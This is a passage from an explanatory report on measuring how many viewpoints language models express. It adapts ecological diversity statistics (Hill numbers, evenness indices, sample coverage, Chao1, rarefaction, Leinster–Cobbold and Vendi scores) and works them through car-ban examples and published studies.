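Richness and evenness can be reported as two separate numbers, but any measure of evenness should at least change when a response moves from a common kind to a rarer one. Gregorius and Gillet, in *The concept of evenness/unevenness*, trace the corresponding rule for diversity measures to Patil and Taillie (1982): diversity should never fall when the frequencies of two kinds move closer together. If one of Sample B's seven clean-air responses argued for safety instead, the split would be 6, 2, 1, 1. Richness would stay at 4, but the Hill number of order 2 would rise from 1.92 to 2.38.

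Ecologists have proposed many evenness measures. Four of them use the number of kinds S and the Hill numbers D₁ and D₂ as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pielou's J | ln D₁ / ln S | Undefined | 0.68 | 1 |
| Heip's index | (D₁ − 1) / (S − 1) | Undefined | 0.52 | 1 |
| Evenness factor | D₁ / S | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Alatalo's ratio | (D₂ − 1) / (D₁ − 1) | Undefined | 0.59 | 1 |

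None of them is fully satisfactory. Jost (2010), in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity*, argues that diversity cannot be split mathematically into independent components for richness and evenness. The evenness factor cannot fall below 0.25 with four kinds but can fall to 0.002 with 512, so the number of kinds limits how uneven a community can be by this measure.

Pielou's J always runs from 0 to 1, but it changes with richness in another way. Jost compares communities whose effective number of species is always half their actual number, so the evenness factor is 0.5 for all of them. J rises from 0.5 with four species to 0.67 with eight, 0.75 with 16 and 0.89 with 512. Someone using J would conclude that the community with 512 species was much more even than the one with four.

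Jost instead splits richness into diversity and inequality. Sample B's four viewpoints equal 2.56 effective viewpoints times an inequality factor of 1.56. This avoids the problem because a community with a given effective number can have any amount of inequality. The split works less well when similarity between kinds also matters. Chen and Grinfeld (2024), in *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness similarity and richness*, point out that a diversity index need not split into evenness, similarity and richness, and that there may be more than one way to split it.

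Evenness alone is a poor target for anyone who wants a model to represent more viewpoints. Sample A has only one viewpoint, and its evenness is either perfect or undefined. Evenness can also fall when a viewpoint is added. Adding one response with a third viewpoint to Sample C would change the split from 5, 5 to 5, 5, 1. The number of effective viewpoints at order 1 would rise from 2 to 2.55, but both Pielou's J and the evenness factor would fall from 1 to 0.85.

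### Fewer words, used more evenly

Srivastava found that richness and evenness can move in opposite directions in text generated by language models. The experiment trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output for nine generations. In each generation, the model produced a set of texts and was then trained further on them. Srivastava varied the temperature used to generate the training texts, but always used the same settings to generate the texts for measurement, and ran each condition with five random seeds.

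At a training temperature of 1, with no unlikely words excluded, the first 13,000 words from generation 9 contained 24% fewer different words than the first 13,000 from the original model. The number of different words is the Hill number of order 0. Collision entropy, the logarithm of the Hill number of order 2, rose by 0.91 bits, so that Hill number rose to nearly 1.9 times its original value. Because diversity fell at order 0 but rose at order 2, the two models' diversity profiles crossed.

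The original model's ten most common words, all grammatical words such as "the", accounted for the whole increase in collision entropy. In longer samples of text, "the" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from the calculation, diversity fell on average at all four orders measured (0, 1, 2 and infinity).

The crossing depended on the training temperature. Srivastava estimated the temperature at which each measure changed from falling to rising over the nine generations:

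| Order q | Temperature at which the change became positive |
|---|---|
| Infinity | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.03 |

At temperatures between 0.93 and 1.03, a researcher could report either a loss or a gain in diversity, depending on the order they chose. Older measures were little help. At a temperature of 1, the change in distinct-2 was close to zero, and its sign varied across seeds.

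The result also depended on sample length. In samples of 1,000 words or fewer, generation 9 used more distinct words than the original model. Richness fell while collision entropy rose for four of the five seeds at 5,000 words, and for all five at the tested lengths from 8,000 words upwards.

This experiment shows that crossing profiles occur with real models, but because it counted words, it gives no evidence about how often they occur with viewpoints.

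When two profiles cross, the model has not necessarily been damaged. Generation 9 was much worse than the original model at predicting human writing. But when Srivastava trained the original model on human text instead, its predictions improved, even though its vocabulary also shrank and its most common word also became less dominant. Srivastava therefore recommends reporting a profile for a stated amount of text, along with a separate measure of quality.

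### One response in a hundred

Suppose a model argues for a car ban in 99 responses out of 100 and against it in one. Whether the model counts as representing the opposing viewpoint depends on the order of the diversity measure, which sets how much weight rare viewpoints get.

| Order q | Effective number of viewpoints |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.02 |

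The argument for a low order is that a rare viewpoint still reaches people when many use the model. In a million responses, about 10,000 would oppose the ban. A low order also makes it easier to see when a minority viewpoint disappears. If the model stopped opposing the ban, its effective number would fall from 2 to 1 at order 0, but only from 1.02 to 1 at order 2. At high orders, the effective number can even rise when viewpoints disappear. This would happen at order 2 if a model moved from Sample B's split to Sample C's, losing two viewpoints.

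In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) favour low orders for image generators. They extended Hill numbers to account for similarity between items and tested the resulting scores on artificial sets of coloured shapes. In a set with four classes, one of them very rare, the order 1 score was about 3, while lower orders came closer to 4. They count this against order 1, although an order 1 score should fall below the number of classes when some are rare. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. For the car-ban model, the score falls from 1.72 to 1.20 across that range, so it still depends heavily on which low order is chosen.

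They also dismiss order 0 as uninformative. For viewpoints, its main weakness is that a single response can add a whole viewpoint to the count, even if that response is incoherent or the grouping method wrongly separated it from the others. A small sample is also likely to miss rare viewpoints. If we draw ten responses from the car-ban model, there is a 90% chance that all ten support the ban.

A high order better reflects what one person is likely to read. Someone who asks the model once has a 1% chance of getting the opposing argument, and two people who each ask once have about a 2% chance of getting different answers. For that purpose, an effective number of 1.02 is a fair description, and it would be misleading to call the model balanced because it can produce both positions. High orders are also less sensitive to occasional grouping errors. Hurlbert notes that the share of differing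 pairs in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the Gini–Simpson index, even when the number of species in the community is unknown.

Order 1 is a compromise with a mathematical justification. Jost notes that it weights each species exactly by its frequency, whereas lower orders favour rare species and higher orders favour common ones. But this weighting is not neutral about pluralism, because it gives the opposing viewpoint an effective contribution of only 0.06, which someone concerned about minority opinions may reasonably reject.

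Like viewpoint entropy, these calculations assume one viewpoint per response. If all 100 responses supported the ban but each included one sentence on the case against it, grouping whole responses would give an effective number of 1. Counting every viewpoint mentioned would give 2, although the opposing case got only a sentence in each response.

*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, warns that Hill numbers favour an even spread, which may not be desirable. This is a drawback when a model should match a population whose opinions are unevenly split. The guide recommends comparing several orders, as Srivastava does for text. For the car-ban model, such a profile would show both that the opposing viewpoint exists and that few readers would find it, which no single order can do. But if two models' profiles cross, they don't produce a ranking, and a developer choosing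 between the models must still decide how much rare viewpoints matter. The developer should decide this before seeing the results, because with samples like B and C the choice of order determines which model scores higher.

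## Estimating viewpoints the sample has not shown

A sample of ten responses from the model that opposes a car ban once in a hundred times may contain only responses that support the ban. Every Hill number calculated from that sample is then 1, even though the model can express two viewpoints. Ecologists have the same problem when they trap insects or count birds, and have developed ways to estimate what a sample has missed. They can often estimate the combined probability of the unseen species fairly well, but not how many there are.

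### Why equal sample sizes are not enough

A viewpoint with a probability of 1% has a 10% chance of appearing at least once in ten responses, a 63% chance in 100 and an almost 100% chance in 1,000. Because larger samples pick up more of the rare viewpoints, a model will usually appear richer in a sample of 1,000 responses than in a sample of 100. Other Hill numbers also depend on sample size, but *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) points out that the bias is smaller at higher orders, where rare kinds count for less.

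Drawing the same number of responses from every model still understates the lead of the more diverse one. If one model has ten equally common viewpoints and another has 20, samples of equal size will, on average, show less than twice as many viewpoints from the second model as from the first.

| Responses drawn | Found in the model with 10 | Found in the model with 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from each | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
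| 20 from each | 8.8 | 12.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 from the first, 20 from the second | 6.5 | 12.8 | 2.0 |

Suppose the second of two models has twice as many viewpoints as the first. On average, 20 responses from each reveal 88% of the first model's viewpoints but only 64% of the second's, so the second appears to have only 1.5 times as many. Drawing just ten responses from the first model reveals about 65% of its viewpoints, close to the second model's 64%, and the ratio is then correct. For this reason, *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) recommends comparing samples that are equally complete instead of equally large.

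### Sample coverage

Sample coverage measures how complete a sample is. For a language model, it is the probability that a new output expresses a viewpoint already in the sample. This usually differs from the share of the model's viewpoints that the sample contains. If a model supports a car ban 99% of the time and opposes it otherwise, a sample containing only support has half of the model's viewpoints but 99% coverage.

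The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed how to estimate coverage from singletons, the kinds that appear exactly once. If the next response expresses a new viewpoint, that viewpoint will be a singleton in the enlarged sample. The order of the responses does not matter, so the last one is as likely to be a singleton as any other. The chance of a new viewpoint is therefore about f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of singletons, and coverage is about 1 − f₁/n. Chao and Jost use a more accurate version that also includes f₂, the number of kinds that appear exactly twice:

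Coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × [(n − 1) f₁ / ((n − 1) f₁ + 2 f₂)]

Sample B has three viewpoints that appear once and none that appear twice, so the part in square brackets is 1 and estimated coverage is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. An eleventh response would therefore have an estimated 30% chance of expressing a new viewpoint. Samples A and C have no viewpoints that appear only once, so their estimated coverage is 1.

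A sample can have high coverage even when the model does not represent most of the viewpoints people hold. Sample A, for example, has an estimated coverage of 1 but contains only one viewpoint. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses "coverage" to mean the share of all valid answers that a model provides. In one of its tests, models wrote about a famous physicist and named only about 6% of the physicists listed on the corresponding Wikipedia page, most often Einstein. The sample coverage of such responses could still be close to 1.

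### Comparing samples at equal coverage

To compare several models, researchers can estimate the coverage of each sample, then reduce the more complete samples at random until all have the same coverage. Ecologists call this reduction rarefaction. The average number of kinds in a random subset of m responses is

Expected kinds = Σ [1 − (n − xᵢ choose m) / (n choose m)]

Here xᵢ is the number of responses that express viewpoint i, and "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the subset leaves out viewpoint i. Any five of Sample B's responses include clean air, and each of the other three viewpoints has an even chance of being among them, so five responses express 2.5 viewpoints on average.

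Chao and Jost give beetle counts from two forest sites at Osa in Costa Rica, one with old trees and one that had regrown. The regrown site has more species in the original data, but its sample is four times as large.

| Comparison | Regrown forest | Old forest | Old ÷ regrown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original samples | 140 species among 976 beetles | 112 species among 237 beetles | 0.8 |
| Equal size | 70 species among 237 beetles | 112 species among 237 beetles | 1.6 |
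| Equal coverage | About 31 species among 55 beetles | 112 species among 237 beetles | 3.6 |

The coverage of the original samples is 93% for the regrown forest and 65% for the old one. Comparing samples of equal size reverses the ranking, but it shows less than half of the difference found at equal coverage.

Chao, Gotelli and colleagues show that Hill numbers of every order keep the doubling property at equal coverage, so a score twice as high can be read as twice the diversity. But the least complete sample limits the coverage at which all the samples can be compared. A comparison at 65% coverage leaves out many of the rare viewpoints that a researcher may care about most.

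### A minimum for the number of unseen viewpoints

Coverage does not determine how many viewpoints are missing, because an unseen 1% of the probability could belong to one viewpoint or to a thousand. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* calls counting all kinds an ill-posed problem because there may be many kinds so rare that no finite sample would show them.

A sample can still suggest a minimum. The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate in 1984 that ecologists call Chao1. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, give it in two parts, where S is the number of kinds in the sample:

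If f₂ > 0: Chao1 = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 f₂)

If f₂ = 0: Chao1 = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁ (f₁ − 1) / 2

Many singletons and few kinds that appear twice suggest that the sample has only begun to reach the rare kinds. The first formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If f₀ is the number of unseen kinds and E denotes an average over many samples, then

E(f₀) × E(f₂) ≥ ((n − 1) / (2n)) × E(f₁)²

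The two sides are equal when all kinds are equally common. Otherwise, the true number of unseen kinds is higher than the formula suggests.

For Sample B, Chao1 is 4 + 0.9 × (3 × 2 / 2) = 6.7, which is 2.7 more viewpoints than the sample contains. For the beetles, the estimate is 284 species in the regrown forest and 463 in the old one.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model to the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" Eight answers named Saudi Arabia, two each named Iran and Kuwait, and one each named Russia, Qatar and Iraq. The simple estimate of the unseen probability, f₁/n, is 3/15 = 0.20. This is close to the assumed true value of 0.21, which the paper divides among 21 further answers with a probability of 1% each. The Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen answers,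 without the factor (n − 1)/n, is 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25, which is a valid minimum but a poor estimate of the assumed 21.

### Why ten responses are too few

Changing one response in Sample B can greatly alter both estimates.

| Change to Sample B | Responses per viewpoint | Coverage | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 6.7 |
| A safety response argues for clean air | 8, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 3.9 |
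| A clean-air response argues for safety | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.82 | 5.8 |
| A clean-air response argues for exemptions | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 10.4 |

Chao, Gotelli and colleagues cite a result that the average squared error of the simple coverage estimate is about 1/n, where n is the number of responses. The typical error is therefore about 0.32 with ten responses, 0.10 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. An estimate of 0.70 from ten responses could come from a sample that missed almost none of the model's output probability or from one that missed more than half of it.

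Chao1 is also a minimum only on average, so the estimate from a single sample can be too high. If a model had only the four viewpoints in Sample B, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, about 6% of samples of ten responses would have exactly one response for each of the three rarer viewpoints, and each of those samples would give an estimate of 6.7 viewpoints.

Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate of unseen probability towards 0.5 as singletons make up more of the sample. It changed the estimate in the oil example from 0.200 to 0.204. On artificial data, the correction performed about as well as the uncorrected estimate, so it does not replace a larger sample.

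These methods also assume that responses are independent draws with fixed probabilities. Separate runs of one model with the same prompt and settings should meet this assumption, but a list of ten arguments in a single response does not, because the model usually avoids repeating itself.

A response that can express several viewpoints is like a trap that can catch several species. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues provide versions of the formulas for data that record only whether each species is present in each trap. A singleton is then a viewpoint that appears in exactly one response, even if that response repeats it.

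The estimate applies only to the sampling method used. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use Chao1 in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt their search has yet to find. They note that the estimate covers what their sampling process has not yet drawn, not what no process could find. Similarly, ten responses to a plain question about cars can't be used to estimate how many viewpoints a model would express only when asked to answer as a shopkeeper.

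### An estimator for small samples of answers

Drawing hundreds of responses to every question takes a lot of compute, and studies of semantic entropy often draw only ten. McCabe and colleagues developed an estimator for samples of this size. They first considered a model whose second most common meaning is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. If such a model has more than four meanings, ten answers can be expected to miss at least one. The usual entropy calculation leaves out the missing meanings, so its estimate tends to be too low.

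McCabe and colleagues call the total number of meanings the semantic alphabet size, and they estimate it as the larger of two numbers. The first is

Alphabet size = k × n / (n − f₁)

where k is the number of groups in the sample. For Sample B, this gives 4 × 10 / 7 = 5.7. The formula treats the share of probability already seen as if it were the share of meanings already seen. The two are equal only if the unseen meanings are, on average, as common as the seen ones. Unseen meanings are usually rarer, so the formula will tend to give too low a number.

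The second number, from earlier work by Lin and colleagues, is a continuous version of the number of groups that can be calculated without sorting the answers. A small model rates how strongly each pair of answers entail each other, and these ratings become the connections in a network. The normalised Laplacian, a matrix describing these connections, has eigenvalues λᵢ, and the second number is the sum of all positive values of 1 − λᵢ. McCabe and colleagues use this number alone when every answer is a singleton, because the first formula would then divide by zero.

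They then correct the entropy. If pᵢ is a group's share of the sample, the adjusted share is aᵢ = pᵢ × k / alphabet size, and

Corrected entropy = −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ / (1 − (1 − aᵢ)ⁿ)

The denominator is the chance that a group with share aᵢ appears in the sample. Dividing by it gives rare groups more weight, to make up for similarly rare groups that the sample missed. With an alphabet size of 5.7, Sample B's viewpoint entropy rises from 1.36 to 2.07 bits, and its effective number of viewpoints from 2.56 to 4.2.

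McCabe and colleagues tested the correction on five models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They did not know the true entropies, so they used estimates from 100 answers as the reference. With ten answers, their method had a lower average squared error than both the uncorrected estimate and a standard ecological correction for every model on every question set. For Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions, the error was 0.69 with their method, 1.79 with no correction and 1.10 with the ecological correction.

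The correction can also overestimate entropy. On three questions, Gemma-3-12B gave answers with only two meanings, one of them very rare. Both meanings happened to appear among the first ten answers, and the corrected entropy was about ten times the reference value.

The questions had short factual answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on arguments. McCabe and colleagues also took the groups as given. They note that if the grouping method wrongly separates equivalent answers, the final entropy can be too high, even though the usual calculation tends to underestimate it.

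### Seventy million claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) drew much larger samples and compared models at equal coverage. They measured epistemic diversity, which they define as the diversity of claims about the world in a model's output, across 27 models and 155 topics. Thirty of the topics were general, such as nuclear weapons and same-sex marriage, and most of the others were people or events associated with one of 12 countries.

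Each model answered 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, on each topic, once without retrieval and once with it. Retrieval adds relevant passages from web pages to the prompt. This gave 1.7 million responses. The researchers compared them with up to 40 web pages per topic from a Google search.

Llama 3.1 70B split the texts into 70 million claims. A smaller model then compared each claim with the six most similar earlier ones and merged claims that entailed each other. The researchers also used embeddings to break up groups of more than 100 claims.

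The researchers reduced the samples for each topic to the lowest coverage that any model reached, then calculated Hill–Shannon diversity (the Hill number of order 1). The search results had much lower coverage than the models' responses, so the researchers reduced the search samples only where their coverage was above that minimum. The scores for search are therefore probably too low.

| Source | Average effective number of claims per topic |
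|---|---|
| Models without retrieval | 940 |
| The same models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the highest-scoring model | 2,621 |
| Web search | 3,110 |

Diversity rose from one model generation to the next in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Small models scored about 219 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored about 186 lower than medium-sized ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so concentrate on fewer claims. The newest model studied is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the results do not show whether the trend continued in 2026.

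Retrieval helped more on some countries' topics than on others. It helped more where the search results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73), and topics about the United States were among those that gained most. The researchers also matched claims made without retrieval to Wikipedia articles. For five of eight countries, the models' claims reflected a significantly wider range of material from the English articles than from the local-language ones.

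### What claims reveal about viewpoints

These results do not show that newer models represent more viewpoints. Most claims in an essay are facts that people on both sides of a debate could accept. "Traffic produces fine particles" and "Many shops depend on passing trade" are different claims, but a person could believe both and either support or oppose a car ban. A model could therefore make thousands of different claims while always supporting the ban.

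Some of the topics are controversial, and some claims about them state a position. The study's score does not separate these from factual claims, so it can't show how much of the increase came from a wider range of positions. To find out, researchers would have to extract only statements of opinion, as Yao did, or group the claims by the conclusion they support.

A higher score also does not imply better information, because false or trivial claims add to the count. Small models may score higher partly because they make more mistakes. Wright and colleagues say that diversity should be considered together with factuality and relevance.

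Grouping errors have a particularly large effect on estimates of unseen viewpoints, because a claim that the software wrongly leaves ungrouped becomes a singleton. Suppose the software correctly groups seven of the ten clean-air responses in Sample A but puts each of the other three in its own group. The counts are then 7, 1, 1 and 1, the same as for Sample B. The Chao1 estimate is 6.7 viewpoints, although the sample contains only one. Drawing more responses doesn't solve this, because it also produces more false singletons.

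Biologists have the same difficulty when they count microbe species from DNA, because a reading error can look like a new species. Chiu and Chao report that species that appear only once can make up more than 60% of the species in such a sample. They replace the observed number of these species with an estimate based on the numbers that appear two, three and four times. The method requires reliable counts of all three, so it can't be used on Sample B, where no viewpoint appears two, three or four times.

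Deleting all singletons is no better, since some are real. Removing them from Sample B would leave only the clean-air viewpoint. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* warns that one common program for cleaning DNA data removes singletons while another keeps them, so the estimated richness can depend on the software.

Wright and colleagues used a language model to check their groups. It rated the groups 4.17 out of 5 on average for how much their claims had in common, but found that 13.79% of the ungrouped claims it checked belonged in an existing group. Grouping by embedding similarity instead reduced that share to 0.4%, but also lowered the average rating to 3.48. Their method therefore produces more false singletons than embedding similarity does, but merges fewer claims that differ.

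Comparing models at equal coverage does not remove this error. If one model varies its wording more than the others, the software may miss more matches among its claims. The extra singletons raise that model's diversity score and lower its estimated coverage, so the comparison may have to use smaller samples from the other models to match that coverage. Wright and colleagues report one error rate for all models together, so part of the rise in diversity from one generation to the next could have come from more varied wording.

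## Allowing for how alike viewpoints are

Hill numbers treat any two kinds as completely different, even if both are arguments for the same ban. Leinster and Cobbold (2012) object in *Measuring diversity* that the usual ecological indices give six species of barnacle the same diversity score as six dramatically different species.

Similarity-weighted measures count two viewpoints as less than two when they are alike. They require a similarity score for each pair, and changing the scores can change which model looks more diverse. In the examples here, a viewpoint has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to another on the same side of the car question unless stated otherwise, and 0 to one on the opposite side.

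| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao's quadratic entropy | Shares, and a difference for each pair of viewpoints | The average difference between two random responses | Differences are symmetric and not negative |
| Leinster–Cobbold diversity | Shares, a similarity for each pair of viewpoints, and an order q | An effective number of wholly different viewpoints | Similarities lie between 0 and 1 |
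| Vendi Score | A similarity for each pair of responses and, in later versions, an order q | An effective number of wholly different responses | The similarities must fit together geometrically |

### The average difference between two responses

The statistician Rao (1980), in *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, defined diversity as the average difference between two individuals drawn at random. Ecologists know this as quadratic entropy and usually cite the journal version from 1982. If pᵢ is the share of viewpoint i and dᵢⱼ is the difference between viewpoints i and j, then

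Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where the sum covers all pairs. If any two different kinds have a difference of 1, Q is the Gini–Simpson index, which is 0.48 for Sample B. With differences of 1 minus similarity, two kinds of pair count for half as much. Clean air and safety come up together in 14% of draws, and trade and freedom of movement in 2%, so Q is 0.48 − 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.40. Sample C's two viewpoints are on opposite sides, so its value stays at 0.50.

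The same approach also measures the difference between two models. A response from B and a response from C differ by 0.55 on average. Rao subtracts the mean of the two samples' own values, 0.45, which leaves 0.10.

This subtraction makes sense only if mixing two populations never gives less diversity than the average of the two, and some sets of differences between viewpoints don't meet that condition. Suppose two opposed viewpoints differ from each other by 1, and a compromise differs from each of them by 0.1. The subtraction then gives a difference of −0.15 between an even split of the opposed viewpoints and a sample that contains only the compromise.

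Like the Gini–Simpson index, quadratic entropy is not an effective number and hardly changes once a sample has many different viewpoints.

### Leinster and Cobbold's effective numbers

Leinster and Cobbold start from how ordinary each kind is. A viewpoint's ordinariness is the average similarity between a response that expresses it and a random response from the sample:

oᵢ = Σ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ, summed over all viewpoints j

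Here Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between viewpoints i and j. In Sample B, clean air has an ordinariness of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.75. Safety has 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45, well above its share of 0.1, because most of the other responses also support a ban. Trade and freedom of movement have 0.15 each. The diversity of order *q* is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ × oᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

As with Hill numbers, this is 1 divided by an average, and the order determines the type of average. The arithmetic mean of ordinariness in Sample B is 0.60, which gives 1.67 at order 2. The geometric mean is 0.52, which gives 1.94 at order 1, and the harmonic mean is 0.40, which gives 2.49 at order 0. If different viewpoints have a similarity of 0, each viewpoint's ordinariness equals its share, and the formula gives Hill numbers. At order 2, the result is always 1/(1 − Q), so it ranks samples the same way quadratic entropy does.

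The measure partly solves the problem of how finely to divide viewpoints. Splitting every viewpoint in Sample B into two equally common versions doubles its Hill numbers, to 5.12 at order 1. If the two versions of each viewpoint have a similarity of 0.9, and different viewpoints still count as wholly different, the Leinster–Cobbold value rises only to 2.70. Leinster and Cobbold see it as a main advantage that merging identical species leaves their measure unchanged and merging nearly identical ones hardly changes it.

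Allowing for similarity can also reverse a ranking, as they show with counts of six butterfly species in an Ecuadorian rainforest. Three of the species belong to the genus *Memphis*, which makes up 72% of the butterflies in the canopy and 41% of those in the understorey. If all species are treated as wholly different, the effective number at order 2 is 3.68 for the canopy and 3.21 for the understorey. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the numbers fall to 2.43 and 2.84, so the understorey ranks as more diverse. They admit that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily, but argue that setting it to 0 would discard relevant information.

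### The Vendi Score

Both of these measures start from shares of viewpoints, which usually means grouping the responses first. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, work directly from the *n* responses. They put the similarity of every pair into an *n* × *n* matrix K, divide it by *n* and calculate the eigenvalues λᵢ, a set of numbers that summarises the pattern of similarities. The score is

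Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the shares in the formula for a Hill number of order 1. Pasarkar and Dieng put them into the general Hill formula to get scores of every other order. They also proved that if different kinds are completely dissimilar, the non-zero eigenvalues equal the shares of the kinds, so the Vendi Score equals the Hill number.

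When two viewpoints are alike, the eigenvalues divide their combined share less evenly. For two viewpoints with shares p₁ and p₂ and similarity *s*, and nothing in common with the rest, the eigenvalues are

λ = (p₁ + p₂)/2 ± √(((p₁ − p₂)/2)² + s² p₁ p₂)

In Sample B, the shares of the two arguments for a ban change from 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.728 and 0.072, and the shares of the two arguments on the other side change from 0.1 each to 0.15 and 0.05. The Vendi Score is 2.35 at order 1 and 1.79 at order 2.

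The matrix has to be positive semidefinite, which means that one could draw each response as an arrow of length 1 so that the cosine of the angle between any two arrows equals the similarity of the two responses. This limits which similarities can occur together. If two opposed viewpoints have a similarity of 0, a compromise can have a similarity of at most 0.71 to both. If the compromise had a similarity of 0.9 to both, one eigenvalue would be negative and its logarithm undefined. People who rate similarity one pair at a time could easily produce such a table. Leinster and Cobbold's formula works on such a table, and even on one in which the similarity of *i* to *j* differs from that of *j* to *i*.

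Computing the eigenvalues takes time proportional to n³, compared with n² for the other two measures. A shortcut makes this much faster when the embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are responses.

### Why the two effective numbers disagree

Sample A has one viewpoint, so its effective number is 1 by either method. The other two samples compare as follows.

| Measure | Sample B | Sample C |
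|---|---|---|
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 0 | 2.49 | 2 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 1 | 1.94 | 2 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Vendi, order 1 | 2.35 | 2 |
| Vendi, order 2 | 1.79 | 2 |

At order 1, Leinster–Cobbold diversity ranks C above B and the Vendi Score ranks B above C, although both use the same responses and the same similarities. The reason is easiest to see at order 2, where the formulas reduce to

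Leinster–Cobbold: 1 / Σ pᵢ pⱼ Zᵢⱼ

Vendi: 1 / Σ pᵢ pⱼ Zᵢⱼ²

The same similarity value lowers the effective number of viewpoints less in the Vendi Score than in Leinster and Cobbold's formula. At order 2, the Vendi Score squares each similarity, so 0.5 counts as only 0.25. The relationship is less simple at order 1, but the effect goes in the same direction. At that order, two equally common viewpoints with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 viewpoints by Leinster and Cobbold's formula and 1.75 by the Vendi Score, which would fall to 1.33 only at a similarity of 0.83. Allowing for similarity lowers B's effective number from 2.56 to 2.35 with the Vendi Score and to 1.94, just below C's, with Leinster and Cobbold's formula.

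Friedman and Dieng also point out that Leinster and Cobbold's formula uses only each item's average similarity to the whole set, so it cannot detect whether features occur in new combinations. For example, suppose two responses have a similarity of 0.5 if they share only their stance or only their reason, 1 if they share both, and 0 if they share neither. One set contains two responses that support a ban for health reasons and two that oppose it for trade reasons. Another contains one response for each of the four combinations of stance and reason. In both sets, each response has an average similarity of 0.5 to the whole set, so the Leinster–Cobbold value is 2 at every order and quadratic entropy is 0.5. The Vendi Score of order 1 is 2 for the first set and 2.83 for the second, which has more viewpoints.

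The same sensitivity is a weakness when the similarity values depend on wording. If a similarity function gives each pair of the ten paraphrases in Sample A a similarity of 0.9 instead of 1, the Leinster–Cobbold value rises from 1 to 1.10 and the Vendi Score of order 1 rises to 1.65. With 100 paraphrases, the values are 1.11 and 2.18. A model with one viewpoint would then have a higher Vendi Score than Sample C, and drawing more responses would raise the score further.

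Friedman and Dieng calculated the score for sets of image captions, using overlapping word sequences to measure similarity. Sets of five human-written captions averaged 4.88, close to the maximum of 5, even though all five described the same picture. They warn that an over-sensitive similarity function makes every set look diverse, and that random noise can also score highly.

The Vendi Score is more useful after the responses are grouped by viewpoint, because paraphrases then have a similarity of exactly 1. It also improves on a plain average of the differences between items. In a test of programs that generate molecules, one program produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The average difference ranked that program among the most diverse, while the Vendi Score ranked it last.

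### Three axioms that popular measures fail

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity*, ask what any reliable measure should do with a fixed number of objects and the distances between them. They propose three axioms:

- Monotonicity: if some distances grow and none shrinks, diversity rises.
- Uniqueness: replacing an object that has no duplicate with a copy of another object lowers diversity.
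- Continuity: diversity has no sudden jumps as distances change.

None of the 14 existing measures they examined satisfies all three. The table shows some of their results.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Smallest distance | No | No | Yes |
| Share of distinct objects | No | Yes | No |
| Determinant of the similarity matrix | No | No | Yes |
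| Leinster–Cobbold diversity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Logarithm of the Vendi Score, order 2 | Yes | No | Yes |

Average distance, which ranks sets of a fixed size in the same order as quadratic entropy, favors objects at the extremes. Placing 16 points in a unit square with four on each corner gives an average of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading them over the whole square gives 0.71. The smallest distance falls to 0 if any two objects are identical, however varied the others are. The determinant of the similarity matrix, which some recommender systems use to choose varied items, can rise when two objects become more alike. In one set of three objects, raising one similarity from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312.

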